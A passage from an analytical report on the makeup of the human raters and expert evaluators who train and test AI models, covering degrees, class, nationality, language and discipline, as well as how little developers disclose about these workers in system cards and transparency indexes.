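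The rule may not last much longer. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII against private employers, told its staff in 2025 to close most pending investigations that alleged only disparate impact. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) declared Title VII's disparate-impact provisions unconstitutional as the EEOC interprets them. The opinion doesn't bind courts, but it would treat common procedures such as aptitude tests and background checks as presumptively job-related and require a plaintiff to name an equally effective alternative that does less harm, according to National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*. On 16 October the EEOC sent the White House a final rule for review, which would withdraw the agency's guidelines on adverse impact and test validation.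 The EEOC's agenda projected that the final rule would be published in November and take effect in January 2027. Until the final rule takes effect, the guidelines still apply to private employers.

Private plaintiffs can still sue afterwards, because the liability comes from the statute, and some states have their own disparate-impact laws. A separate EEOC proposal matters more to outsiders who want to know who passes, because it would end the duty to keep data for analyzing selection procedures by race, sex and ethnicity. If vendors are right that their raters are contractors, that duty may never have covered them, but its repeal would make such figures rarer everywhere.

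The Labor Department has proposed a simpler, two-factor test of who counts as a contractor, according to National Law Review's *Federal Employment Rules Scrapped, with More on the Chopping Block* (2026). That test does not determine who counts as an employee under Title VII.

### Degrees and family background

A degree requirement is a filter, and official statistics approximate its pass rates. The figures that follow describe the people a vendor could recruit, not the raters themselves.

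In the 38 member countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), most of them rich, an average of 20% of people aged 25 to 64 had a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification in 2025, 14% had a master's and 1% had a doctorate. These figures come from *Gute Abschlüsse, alte Probleme*, a summary of the OECD's latest education comparison in the Austrian newspaper Tiroler Tageszeitung. A vendor that requires a bachelor's degree can therefore choose from about a third of adults in these countries, and one that requires a doctorate from about 1%. The eligible share is often smaller elsewhere. In India, Indonesia and South Africa, more than a third of people aged 25 to 34 have not finished upper secondary school.

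Family background strongly affects who completes higher education. OECD's *To what level have adults studied?* reports that, on average in OECD countries, 70% of people aged 25 to 34 with at least one parent educated beyond secondary school have completed some higher education. The figure is 44% for people whose parents stopped at upper secondary school and 26% for those whose parents did not finish it. The lowest rate is 0.37 of the highest, the same ratio as the bell curves give at a cutoff that passes 10% of the higher-scoring group. If the groups with the lowest and highest rates were equally large, requiring higher education would produce a pool in which 73% came from the more educated families, before any testing.

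The best source for doctorates is the Survey of Earned Doctorates, an annual census of people who complete research doctorates at American universities. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), a federal agency, sponsors it. Of the 49,983 graduates in 2024 who reported their parents' education, 71% had a parent with at least a bachelor's degree and 16% had no parent who went beyond high school. NCSES's *Educational attainment of research doctorate recipients' parents* breaks these figures down by field, using the better-educated parent when a graduate reported two.

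| Field of doctorate | A parent has a research doctorate | No parent has a bachelor's degree |
|---|---|---|
| Business | 16.0% | 31% |
| Computer and information sciences | 14.8% | 28% |
| Biological and biomedical sciences | 12.9% | 27% |
| Engineering | 12.3% | 26% |
| Visual and performing arts | 12.3% | 23% |
| Humanities | 12.1% | 27% |
| Mathematics and statistics | 12.1% | 27% |
| Education | 8.6% | 40% |
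| Health sciences | 8.2% | 35% |
| All fields | 11.9% | 29% |

A developer that needs raters for lesson plans will recruit people from somewhat less privileged families than one that needs raters for code. These differences between fields are small compared with the difference in family background between people with doctorates and everyone else.

Morgan, LaBerge and colleagues (2022), in *Socioeconomic roots of academic faculty*, measured that larger difference for American professors. They surveyed tenured and tenure-track staff at PhD-granting departments in eight disciplines, and 7,204 of them reported their parents' education. Some 22.2% had a parent with a PhD. Around the time the professors were born, 0.9% of American adults held a PhD, a ratio of about 25. But the census counts individuals, and most children have two parents who might hold the degree. If no household contained two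 PhDs, the share of children with a PhD parent would be twice the share of adults with a PhD, and the ratio would fall to about 12. Morgan and colleagues therefore give a range of 12 to 25. Only 15.4% of the professors they approached gave this information, and those with academic parents may have been more willing to answer, though such a bias could hardly explain a gap this large.

The professors were also about twice as likely as other PhD holders to have a parent with a PhD, and the rate nearly doubles at prestigious universities. Stansbury and Rodriguez (2024), in *The Class Gap in Career Progression*, found that among people with PhDs in the same field from the same institution, first-generation college graduates were 13% less likely to end up tenured at a leading research university than those who had a parent with a graduate degree other than a PhD. A vendor that prefers professors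 to other PhD holders, or people from famous employers to people from obscure ones, selects by class a second time, after the degree has already done so.

The evidence is thinner for physicians and lawyers because the doctorate survey excludes professional degrees such as the MD and JD. Morgan and colleagues cite earlier research in which the children of people with doctorates or professional degrees were increasingly overrepresented among holders of these degrees. This suggests that physicians and lawyers have a class profile similar to that of doctorate holders, but it doesn't provide a figure.

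A degree is also a noisy sign of competence. Education Week's *Post-High-School Outcomes Vary Around the World. How Do U.S. Graduates Stack Up?* (2026) reports that 18% of workers with degrees in the 2026 OECD data lacked solid foundations in literacy, numeracy and practical problem-solving. This is a reason to test people as well as ask for their diplomas, but a test given only to degree holders would still miss able people without degrees.

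### Citizenship, sex and discipline

In 2024 people on temporary visas earned 61% of American doctorates in computer and information sciences, 54% of those in engineering and 51% of those in mathematics and statistics, according to NCSES's *Doctorate Recipients from U.S. Universities*. Across science and engineering as a whole they earned 38%. According to AAU, an association of research universities, 68% of international science and engineering doctorate recipients are still in the United States about ten years after graduation. A pool of mathematicians who all live in America could easily be half foreign-born, and a vendor that reported only where its raters live would hide this.

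Citizenship is also related to class and sex. Some 34% of the visa holders came from families without a bachelor's degree, against 27% of citizens and permanent residents. This comparison probably understates the visa holders' class background, because a generation ago bachelor's degrees were rarer among parents in China or India than in the United States. The sex difference is clearer. Women earned 54% of the doctorates that went to citizens and permanent residents, 38% of those that went to visa holders, and 48% overall. A vendor that rejected everyone on a temporary visa would raise the share of women among its potential recruits by six percentage points, even if it did not intend to.

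The sex ratio of those who pass also depends on which degree is required. In OECD countries, 55% of women aged 25 to 34 have completed higher education, compared with 42% of men, but only about 1% of either sex hold a doctorate. In the American figures, women earned 45% of doctorates in science and engineering and 61% of those in other fields. Requiring a degree of any kind therefore favours women, while requiring a doctorate in science or engineering slightly favours men.

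The mix of disciplines also shifts as the required degree rises. About 26% of adults with higher education in OECD countries studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics. Among the 2024 American doctorate recipients who reported their parents' education, about 60% were in the natural sciences, computing, engineering or mathematics. That figure excludes psychology, the social sciences and health research, which NCSES also counts under science and engineering. The comparison is rough because the two populations differ in country and age, but it suggests that a vendor seeking doctorates in any subject would get a pool weighted towards technical fields. However, most vendors seek particular experts for particular projects. In those cases the client's order, for example for 500 historians, determines the mix, however few historians graduate each year.

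### Countries

The country with the most potential raters depends on the qualification required. India awarded the most first degrees in science and engineering in an earlier NCSES comparison, *International Comparisons of S&E Higher Education*, so a vendor that requires a technical bachelor's degree should find its largest supply there. China leads in science and engineering doctorates, having overtaken the United States in 2019. In NCSES's latest count, Chinese institutions awarded 53,000 in 2022 and American institutions awarded 45,000 in 2023, both far more than in any other country.

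These figures count degrees awarded each year, so they describe new graduates better than all existing experts, whose makeup probably still strongly reflects America's longer history of large doctoral programmes. They also record where people studied rather than their citizenship, and many of the American degrees went to Chinese and Indian citizens.

Under the share formula, residence rules appear to affect a pool's makeup more than most tests do. Mercor, for example, excludes residents of mainland China. If a vendor with that rule recruited new science doctorates only from the United States and China, China would account for 54% of the potential applicants but none of the pool, apart from graduates who had moved abroad. An English test would have the same effect on a group's share only if every member of the group failed it.

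### Who applies

The number of people a country, class or discipline contributes to a pool is its number of qualified people, times the fraction who apply, times the fraction of applicants who pass. These education statistics count qualified people, whether or not they apply, and the pass rate can be guessed from a vendor's tests. The application rate could differ between groups by more than either of the other two factors.

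Pay is the most obvious reason application rates would differ between countries. Mercor's advertised floor for physicians is $110 an hour, which may not attract an American specialist, but a doctor who earns $1,000 a month could earn that in a little over nine hours. Suppose two countries have 100,000 physicians each. In the richer one, 1% apply and 20% of those pass, which yields 200 raters. In the poorer one, 6% apply and only 10% of those pass, perhaps because the interview is in English, which yields 600. The poorer country's physicians make up 75% of the pool despite passing at half the rate, so someone judging from pass rates alone would wrongly expect most raters to come from the richer country.

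The example assumes that physicians in both countries are equally likely to see the notice, but location rules often prevent this. It is unclear whether degree holders in low-wage countries actually apply at higher rates. They have a strong economic incentive to apply, but they also face strong obstacles, including payment systems and the cost of a quiet room.

Need and spare time also vary within rich countries. Of the 58,131 people who earned American doctorates in 2024, 33,765 had definite jobs or postdoctoral posts in the United States, according to NCSES. The rest include people with posts abroad and people who did not answer, so fewer than the remaining 24,366 were still looking for work. The share with a definite job fell in every broad field of science and engineering between 2023 and 2024, including by six percentage points in both mathematics and the physical sciences. Rating suits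 people without a definite job because it is part-time, remote and quick to start. It also suits parents at home with small children, retired professionals and people between contracts. Surgeons with full schedules and professors with new grants have less reason to do it.

This particularly weakens the inference about class. If first-generation graduates are less likely to win tenure at a leading university, more of them may look for other income, including rating work. About 12% of all doctorate holders have a parent with a doctorate, compared with the 22% that Morgan and colleagues found among professors, and the lower figure is probably a better starting point for a pool of PhDs. It could still be too high if people with family money seldom need the work, or too low if people hear about the work mainly through well-connected networks. A pool of graduates will almost certainly come from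 better-educated families than the public does, but it is hard to say how much better-educated.

Persistence matters too, because people can apply to many projects. If the decisions are independent, someone with a 10% chance at each of three projects has a 27% chance of joining at least one. A stronger candidate who applies only once, with a 20% chance, is less likely to get in. Groups that need the income more will probably apply more often.

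An estimate of who is admitted can depend heavily on the one unknown, the rate at which each group applies. In the United States, visa holders earned 51% of new mathematics doctorates in 2024. If they applied at the same rate as everyone else but passed an English-language interview half as often, they would make up 34% of those admitted. If student visa conditions also halved their application rate, their share would fall to 21%. If weak job prospects doubled their application rate instead, their share would be 51%, and the makeup of the pool would not reveal that the two groups had passed the interview at different rates.

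## Who passed: published accounts of rater pools

Without application rates, the surest way to learn who is in a rater pool is to ask its members. A few developers did this between 2020 and 2022, when most of their raters were general crowdworkers. Since developers turned to experts, most published descriptions have covered people who write or grade evaluations, which are tests of what a finished model can do. These people may not have helped train any model.

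### Training raters from 2020 to 2022

OpenAI used raters' preference comparisons to train models to write summaries. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports that the 21 raters who answered an optional, anonymous survey had a range of nationalities, ages and educational backgrounds, but were more likely to be White and American.

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors as raters for InstructGPT, and 19 answered its survey. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports only percentages, which imply that 18 of them stated a nationality. Four were Filipino, four Bangladeshi and three American, and there was one each from Albania, Brazil, Canada, Colombia, India, Uruguay and Zimbabwe. Fourteen of the 19 were under 35. Seventeen had a degree, although OpenAI's selection tests did not ask for one. Seven of them had a master's, and none of the 19 had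 a doctorate.

Americans could have made up anywhere from 8% to 63% of the team, depending on how many of the other 22 contractors were American. The survey's categories fitted the raters badly. Ten people called themselves Southeast Asian, but the Philippines is the only Southeast Asian country among the reported nationalities. The survey offered no South Asian option, so most of the Bangladeshis probably chose Southeast Asian.

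Google had a higher response rate. *LaMDA* (2022), which describes an early conversational model, reports that 86% of the volunteers who held conversations for the project answered the survey. However, Google had removed identities from the data, so anyone who volunteered several times was counted each time. Google acknowledged that people aged 25 to 34 were overrepresented among its crowdworkers, as it had expected from how it recruited them.

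Anthropic surveyed two groups of crowdworkers. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes a "select" group of around 30, who regularly received high-priority tasks, and a larger general group, who mainly tried to provoke harmful replies. Among those who answered, 20 of 28 select workers (71%) and 74 of 115 general workers (64%) had a degree.

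*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) gives more detail about the general group. Both papers report the same 115 answers, so they apparently rely on one survey. The 115 respondents belonged to a pool of 324 people in the United States, of whom 307 came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. These crowdworkers had degrees at about twice the national rate, which was 33% according to the census figure the paper cites. Anthropic did not know what subjects the workers were expert in, so the high share of graduates probably reflects who uses such platforms. Only one of the 115 identified as Hispanic or Latino, compared with nearly a fifth of Americans.

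At each turn of a conversation, the model produced two replies and the worker chose the more harmful one. Anthropic left "harmful" undefined, so the reward model reflected the workers' own ideas of harm. About 50 workers made some 80% of the 38,961 attacks, roughly 620 each, so their ideas counted far more than those of the other workers, who averaged fewer than 30. The survey was anonymous, so Anthropic could not tell whether its most prolific workers resembled the others.

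Work was also unevenly divided in the select group, where about half the members came from Mechanical Turk but supplied 80 to 85% of the comparisons in a typical week. These workers tended to take on more work than the Upwork half, and payment by the task encouraged them to finish conversations quickly.

### A multilingual pool from 2025

Few later training pools come with any description of their members. *MENLO* (Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues, 2025) is a partial exception, in which Meta researchers studied whether models write like native speakers in 47 language varieties, including Mexican Spanish, Kenyan Swahili and Urdu in Latin letters. They recruited native speakers from the regions where people use each variety and screened more than 1,000 of them, using tests to remove unreliable annotators. At least three people scored each pair of replies from 1 to 5 on one of four qualities: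 fluency, tone, local tone and local facts.

The researchers trained judge models on part of the resulting 81,014 annotations, then used one judge as a reward model to train Qwen3-4B, a small open model. Human raters found that Qwen3-4B's answers improved, though by less than automatic judges estimated. The annotators' preferences had therefore changed how a model writes. Because this was a research experiment, it is weak evidence about who rates answers for Meta's products.

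Whitehouse and colleagues also gave a few annotators extra influence, training one or two experts per language to give the others feedback and provide reference scores for some replies. When they tested automatic judges, they treated the expert's score as correct where one existed and otherwise averaged the ordinary annotators' scores, so one or two people could settle what counted as natural Danish or Thai. They describe recruitment by language and region but don't mention degrees or occupations.

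### Experts who write and grade evaluations

An evaluation influences a model only indirectly, for instance when a developer keeps adjusting the model's training until its score rises. But evaluation experts are useful evidence about expert raters, because developers and vendors recruit both from much the same labour market.

GPQA is a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by experts in those subjects. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that people who held or were studying for a PhD in the relevant field answered 65% correctly. Skilled people from outside the field answered 34% correctly, despite spending over half an hour per question on average with unrestricted web access. Credentials clearly identify people who know more about questions this hard.

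The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the vendor Scale AI collected the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam through an open contest. Human reviewers, all with graduate degrees, saw a question only if leading models had failed it. Some 70,000 attempts yielded about 13,000 such questions. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) reports nearly 1,000 contributors from more than 500 institutions in 50 countries. Most were professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees, even though the contest tested questions rather than credentials. It offered $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the top 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Everyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper, which is worth far more to academics than to people outside academia.

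HealthBench is OpenAI's test of medical conversations. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* quotes a description of its contributors as 262 physicians from 60 countries, with 49 languages and 26 specialties between them. National Law Review's *HealthBench* specifies that these are countries where the physicians have practised.

OpenAI also built GDPval, a test of professional work. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) started from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP. Within each sector, they chose the occupations with the largest total pay among those done mostly on a computer, 44 in all. They then recruited experts to write tasks based on their own work, and other experts to rank the results without knowing who or what had produced them.

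The experts recruited by Patwardhan and colleagues needed at least four years in their occupation and a résumé that showed recognition, promotion and management responsibility. They also had to pass a video interview, a background check and a quiz. On average they had 14 years' experience. The paper lists dozens of their former employers, from Goldman Sachs to Kmart. Most of these employers are American, with a few British ones such as Barclays and BBC News. The account of recruitment does not include a headcount or the experts' nationalities.

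The Russian benchmark POLLUX drew its experts from a different mix of subjects. *Eye of Judgement* (Martynov, Mordasheva and colleagues, 2025) describes the work of a team based mainly at Sber, a Russian bank that develops one of the models they tested. The team selected, trained and examined experts for ten panels. Five panels covered styles of writing: literature, science, journalism, official documents and conversation. The other five consisted of editors, translators, and specialists in programming, in science and mathematics, and in finding information. The experts wrote all 2,100 prompts without consulting the internet or printed sources.

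In the table, a dash marks a detail that these accounts do not give.

| Pool and purpose | Number and recruitment | Education | Countries and languages | Disciplines | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, training | 19 of about 40 contractors, from Upwork and Scale AI | 89% had a degree, none a doctorate | 4 Filipinos, 4 Bangladeshis, 3 Americans, 7 others; mostly English prompts | — | Who the other raters were |
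| Anthropic's general workers, training | 115 of 324, mostly from Mechanical Turk | 64% had a degree | United States | — | Who made most of the judgments |
| Anthropic's select workers, training | 28 of about 30, from Upwork and Mechanical Turk | 71% had a degree | Mechanical Turk half in the United States | — | Who made most of the judgments |
| MENLO, evaluation and a training experiment | Over 1,000 native speakers screened by test | — | 47 language varieties | — | Occupation and schooling |
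| GPQA, evaluation | Experts who wrote and checked 448 questions | PhD held or in progress, for the experts whose scores are known | — | Biology, physics, chemistry | Nationality |
| Humanity's Last Exam, evaluation | Nearly 1,000, through an open contest | Mostly academics and holders of graduate degrees | Institutions in 50 countries; English | 41% of questions in mathematics | Contributors per country |
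| HealthBench, evaluation | 262 physicians | Medical training | Practice in 60 countries; 49 languages | 26 medical specialties | Physicians per country |
| GDPval, evaluation | Professionals chosen by résumé, interview and quiz | At least 4 years' experience, 14 on average | Mostly American employers | 44 American occupations | Headcount and nationality |
| POLLUX, evaluation | Ten panels, selected and examined | Experts in each panel's field | Russian | Mainly language and writing | How experts in other languages would judge |

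### What vendors' network figures count

Vendors give much larger numbers, but these usually count people who could work as raters, so they are of little use for describing those who do. If Handshake had as many active raters as Mercor, they would be about one in 600 of the students and alumni on its recruiting site. Turing's count of software developers has the same weakness. A vendor could truthfully advertise members from 1,500 universities even if a few of those universities supplied most of its raters.

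Paid referrals like Mercor's probably make a pool's members more alike, since a chemist who earns a bonus for recommending someone will usually recommend another chemist, perhaps a former classmate. More useful figures would be the number of people paid in the past month, by country and degree, and each group's share of paid hours.

### Language

Some studies require raters to know English even when the research covers other languages. *JuICE* (2026) tests whether models can spot cultural errors in text about the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh. Its 44 annotators had to be proficient in both English and the main local language, and to have spent at least half their lives in the country they judged.

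The people who met these conditions were hardly typical of their countries. In Bangladesh, 13 of the 14 annotators were men and ten were 24 or younger. In South Korea, nine of the ten were women and eight were 24 or younger. The English requirement may partly explain why so many were young, though recruiting through universities would have a similar effect. An elderly Bangladeshi woman who spoke no English could not have joined, and she might have noticed different errors, such as ones about weddings or cooking.

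Coverage of many languages can also rest on very few people. *CulturALL* (2026), another test of cultural knowledge, used 15 volunteers from universities and industrial laboratories for 14 languages, with two for Chinese and one for each of the others. Chinese nationals also judged the Korean, Spanish, English and Japanese material. The study required non-native speakers to have lived and studied in the language community for more than five consecutive years, but its entry for the annotator for Japanese lists ten years of study and one year of residence.

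MENLO had far more annotators and included about 137 examples for each variety. Danish, with some six million speakers, therefore has about as much coverage as the Chinese of mainland China. But the overall language coverage still depends on which varieties the researchers chose. Nineteen of the 47 are European, while only two, Kenyan Swahili and Egyptian Arabic in Latin letters, are specific to an African country. Tamil, Hausa and Amharic are absent, though each has tens of millions of speakers.

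The list also includes Persian for Iran, Urdu for Pakistan, Ukrainian for Ukraine and Swahili for Kenya. Mercor accepts no residents of those four countries, so a developer that relied on Mercor alone would have to recruit speakers who live elsewhere.

Even native speakers may work on questions first written in English. Whitehouse and colleagues wrote templates in English, then had native speakers translate them and insert local details such as holidays. One template asks how to politely request a second helping at a family gathering. A Korean annotator who can mark a reply as rude still can't easily add the question that a Korean would have asked instead. Whitehouse and colleagues acknowledge that prompts written independently in each language would better capture how its speakers structure a conversation.

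Translation is the clearest case for a demanding language requirement, because a person who reads only one of the two languages cannot tell whether a translation is faithful. *Beyond Prompts* (2026), a study of models that grade translations, used 35 professional translators who were native speakers of Russian with verified advanced English. They passed a selection test, in which they corrected translations and checked facts against sources, and were then interviewed. Another 82 assessors had the same training in the grading method but did not take the test.

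### Nationality

A count of countries gives almost no information about how many people come from each. If each of HealthBench's 262 physicians counted for only one country, 59 countries could have supplied one physician each and the remaining country 203, or 77% of the total. Every country could also have supplied four or five. Both pools would have "physicians from 60 countries". Physicians who have practised in several countries make the figure even less informative, since a British doctor who spent a year in Malawi may add both countries to the list.

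*Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas? (2026)* gives the full breakdown by nationality for a smaller pool. Its 61 annotators compared ways out of moral dilemmas, some written by people and some by models. The pool included ten nationalities, but 92% of the annotators were citizens of five countries where English is widely spoken: 21 were British, 15 American, eight Canadian, six Australian and six South African. The other five were Romanian, Zimbabwean, South Korean, Kenyan and Nigerian.

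One way to express such imbalance is the effective number of countries. If *p* is each country's share of the pool, then

effective number of countries = 1 / Σ p²

The sum is the chance that two raters drawn at random (with the same person allowed twice) share a nationality. The effective number is 10 if ten countries have equal shares, and close to 1 if one country supplies almost everyone. For the moral dilemmas pool it is 4.6. The 18 InstructGPT raters who stated a nationality also came from ten countries but were more evenly spread, with an effective number of 6.8. For HealthBench it could be anything from 1.7 to about 59, again if each physician counts once.

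Even a full list of nationalities would need weighting by the work each person did. Suppose a pool has ten raters from each of ten countries, and the raters from one country make half of all the judgments while the other nine countries split the rest evenly. The effective number of countries is 10 by headcount but only 3.6 by judgments. Differences this large seem realistic because, by Anthropic's figures, a small minority of its workers produced most of the data.

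These accounts also use "country" in different senses, so their country figures can't meaningfully be added across pools. The word means citizenship for InstructGPT, residence for Anthropic, the location of an institution for Humanity's Last Exam, and a place of medical practice for HealthBench. An Indian citizen who teaches at a Canadian university would count under India for InstructGPT and under Canada for Humanity's Last Exam.

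### Discipline

The published descriptions of the 2022 training pools give raters' level of education but not their fields. For evaluations, the subject of the test largely determines the experts' disciplines. GPQA covers only three natural sciences, which leaves out historians. In Humanity's Last Exam, 82% of questions concern mathematics, natural science, medicine, computing or engineering, and 9% concern the humanities and social sciences together. These are shares of questions rather than people, and one mathematician may have written several. The organisers prohibited open-ended questions and subjective interpretation, which makes marking reliable but excludes much of what literary scholars and philosophers do.

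Tests of writing recruit mostly from the humanities and social sciences. *RAVEL* (2026) hired 36 people to grade models' writing, and 29 of them had studied subjects such as literature, history, philosophy, journalism, sociology and psychology. The other seven came from engineering and computing. For the scores it planned to publish, the project asked the five graders who had agreed most with the others to recheck everything. Graders with unusual taste were therefore unlikely to be chosen for this final check.

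Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* maps which occupations AI benchmarks cover. Mercor compared 29 benchmarks with a Labor Department list of 18,797 tasks across 923 occupations. A language model matched each benchmark question to the tasks it resembled, and Mercor counted a task as covered if at least five questions matched it. Only 924 tasks, spread over 208 occupations, met this threshold. Mercor estimates that 90% of American working hours go to tasks with little or no coverage.

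| Job family | Occupations covered | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Computing and mathematics | 29 of 36 | 81% |
| Community service | 10 of 14 | 71% |
| Legal | 5 of 7 | 71% |
| Business and finance | 33 of 48 | 69% |
| Office and administration | 21 of 51 | 41% |
| Management | 21 of 56 | 38% |
| Architecture and engineering | 19 of 56 | 34% |
| Arts and media | 13 of 40 | 33% |
| Sales | 6 of 22 | 27% |
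| Science | 15 of 60 | 25% |
| Education and libraries | 9 of 62 | 15% |
| Healthcare practitioners | 12 of 89 | 13% |

These are 12 of the 22 job families, and six of the 22 have no covered occupations. Coverage is better for occupations with higher total wages. For example, the benchmarks cover many of the tasks lawyers do but hardly any done by legal secretaries and court clerks, whose work is similarly exposed to AI.

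The low figure for healthcare partly reflects how Mercor chose its benchmarks. It included only those in which a model carries out work, and left out those in which it answers questions or gives advice, the kind of responses physicians grade in HealthBench. It also excluded benchmarks that leading models already do well on, and limited the number per job family because software engineering and research would otherwise have dominated. Mercor calls the results provisional.

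The map shows where tests exist, but not who wrote them or who trains models. A single lawyer could write the five questions that make a task count as covered. Still, a developer that tests models on lawyers' work will need lawyers more than court clerks to write realistic tasks. If developers choose training projects the way they choose tests, expert pools will contain many programmers, financiers and lawyers, but few librarians or dental hygienists.

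### Class

Published descriptions of rater pools almost never record parents' education or household income, so class is the hardest of the four dimensions to assess. A rater's own degree is a poor substitute for this information, because a graduate may be the first in her family to finish school.

GDPval also required its experts to have a record of promotion and management as well as experience, which excludes a competent accountant who never supervised anyone. The occupations it covers are well paid. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate that a task in the public part of the test takes 404 minutes on average and would cost $361 at the occupation's median wage, or about $54 an hour. That is more than twice what the typical American worker earns, and they add that the experts they recruited would probably cost more.

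Expert work is not always well paid, however. The annotators who judged moral dilemmas all had degrees, and five had doctorates, but they earned an average of $9.25 an hour. POLLUX's experts earned $10.73, about a tenth of Mercor's reported average, though prices are lower in Russia than in the United States. People with better options are unlikely to work at those rates, so such pools may contain more students and underemployed graduates. In RAVEL's pool, 23 of the 36 graders were studying for a master's or doctorate. A doctoral student may have little income but wealthy parents, so pay and family background need separate questions.

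Workers' organisations may be better placed than employers to ask about money. TechEquity and Alphabet Workers Union-CWA's *AI Raters/Data Workers Survey* invites people in the United States who contribute to AI systems to describe their work experience anonymously. It supports policy proposals and worker organising. Volunteers may be unhappier with their jobs than the average rater, or in closer contact with unions, and the survey does not cover raters outside the United States. It would be better suited to studying working conditions than to estimating the background of the whole workforce.

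Raters do not seem to mind personal questions in an anonymous survey. Anthropic asked general crowdworkers about their sexual orientation, ethnicity and disabilities, among other things, and at most two of the 115 respondents chose "prefer not to say" for any question. A question about their parents' schooling, like the one in the annual American survey of new doctorates, would have allowed a comparison with the general population.

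## What developers disclose about their raters

Developers are better placed than anyone else to ask raters such questions, and they already publish long documents about their models. The main one is the system card (also called a model card), which describes how a developer trained and tested a model and what safeguards it added. European law now also requires a public summary of a model's training data, and researchers led by Stanford University grade companies on how much they reveal. In these documents, companies often describe the tasks raters do but very seldom describe the raters themselves.

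### System cards

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published when the model was released in July 2026, is more than 190 pages long, and its paragraph about raters is 65 words. People hired through data work platforms choose between answers, evaluate safety and test the model adversarially, by trying to make it misbehave. Anthropic promises to work only with platforms that share its belief in fair pay and commit to safe working conditions regardless of location. The paragraph does not name the platforms or countries, or give the workers' number, languages, education, fields or how they were selected.

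Anthropic calls the people who compared Claude's answers "crowd workers", so the card's paragraph about them may leave out experts altogether. If physicians wrote rubrics for Claude, their work might come under the "public and private datasets" that the card lists among the training data, but readers cannot tell. The card also reports Claude's results on HealthBench, a rival's test. More information is available about the physicians behind that test than about the people who compared Claude's answers.

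The 2025 card for Claude 4 was slightly more informative, because it listed data-labelling services and paid contractors among Anthropic's sources of training data. The Opus 5 list omits both. This hardly means that Anthropic stopped using them, since the Opus 5 card keeps the paragraph about crowd workers almost word for word. The *Anthropic Transparency Report*, compiled by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, quotes the Claude 4 card's passages on training data and crowd workers.

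Anthropic did change one phrase in that paragraph, its reference for the wellness standards that platforms must follow. In 2025 it cited its Inbound Services Agreement, which is public. In 2026 it cites "our procurement contracts" instead, which gives readers much less help in finding the standards.

OpenAI was no more specific about its 2025 models o3 and o4-mini. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* quotes their card, which lists information that "human trainers and researchers provide or generate" as part of the training data. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*. Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* reproduces Meta's description of Llama 4's training data, which mentions public Facebook and Instagram posts and people's conversations with Meta AI, but not raters.

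All three companies used to publish more about their raters. OpenAI surveyed its InstructGPT raters, Anthropic reported how many of its crowdworkers had degrees, and Meta published the pass marks Llama 2's raters had to reach. Those details appeared in research papers, whose readers expect a description of the participants. System cards developed around safety testing, and the companies seem not to have continued the practice there. The omission may therefore be partly unintentional, though the companies' stated reasons suggest that some of it is deliberate.

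### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

A foundation model is a large model that people can adapt to many uses. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores the companies that make these models on 100 indicators, each worth one point. For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Seven of the 13 submitted reports about themselves. The researchers gathered the information on the other six, including Anthropic, with some help from an AI agent.

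Three of the indicators concern data that people create or annotate for a model:

- **Sources.** The company must name its five largest sources of new human-generated data by volume, such as an in-house team or a vendor.
- **Instructions.** It must publish the instructions it gives to each of those sources.
- **Labour practices.** For each source it must give the workers' pay, any country where at least 25% of them are located, and a description of their labour protections. A company also earns this point by disclosing that it is not aware of the labour practices.

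Stanford publishes a separate report on each company. These are the scores for six of them, with the reason each gave for what it left out.

| Company | Sources | Instructions | Labour practices | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 1 | 1 | 1 | Acquired no new human-generated data |
| Writer | 0 | 1 | 1 | Not aware of its suppliers' labour practices |
| Anthropic | 0 | 0 | 0 | Details are proprietary |
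| Google | 0 | 0 | 0 | Safety and security |
| Meta | 0 | 0 | 0 | None given |
| OpenAI | 0 | 0 | 0 | None given |

According to Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*, IBM received all three points without describing any workers because it told the researchers that it had acquired no "net new human-generated data" for its Granite models. Raters' judgments could still have influenced Granite in other ways. IBM licenses data from four suppliers, including Scale, the vendor through which OpenAI found some of InstructGPT's raters. IBM also generated synthetic data with other companies' models, including versions of Mixtral and Phi, which raters may well have helped to train.

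Writer, which sells AI to businesses, got its labour point for stating that where other companies' employees had produced its data, it was not aware of those companies' practices. This seems strange to reward, though the statement does tell outsiders something useful. Writer's alignment data, which is used to train a model on what people prefer, contained 20 million pairs. Some of those pairs may be machine-made, but a company can evidently buy human judgments on a large scale without learning where the people live or what they earn.

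Writer's report is nevertheless the most informative of the six about expertise. Stanford CRFM's *Writer Transparency Report* states that annotators of financial material had to know financial accounting. Medical experts checked pairs of drugs and diagnoses and rewrote physicians' notes in everyday language, and legal experts divided documents into clauses and obligations. Writer gave these details in its answer about instructions. No indicator required the company to describe its annotators' qualifications.

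Anthropic acknowledged that it uses internal teams and various outside vendors, but withheld other details. Stanford credited the company with significant information about protections but gave it no labour point because it disclosed no pay figures. The researchers also knew of instructions in Anthropic's older papers, but could not tell whether the company still used them.

Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* reproduces general guidelines that Google provided and had worked on with the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit. They include paying workers above the local living wage and choosing "appropriate workers for the desired task". The guidelines Google quotes don't define which workers are appropriate, so they don't show outsiders how credentials are screened.

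#### What a full score would reveal

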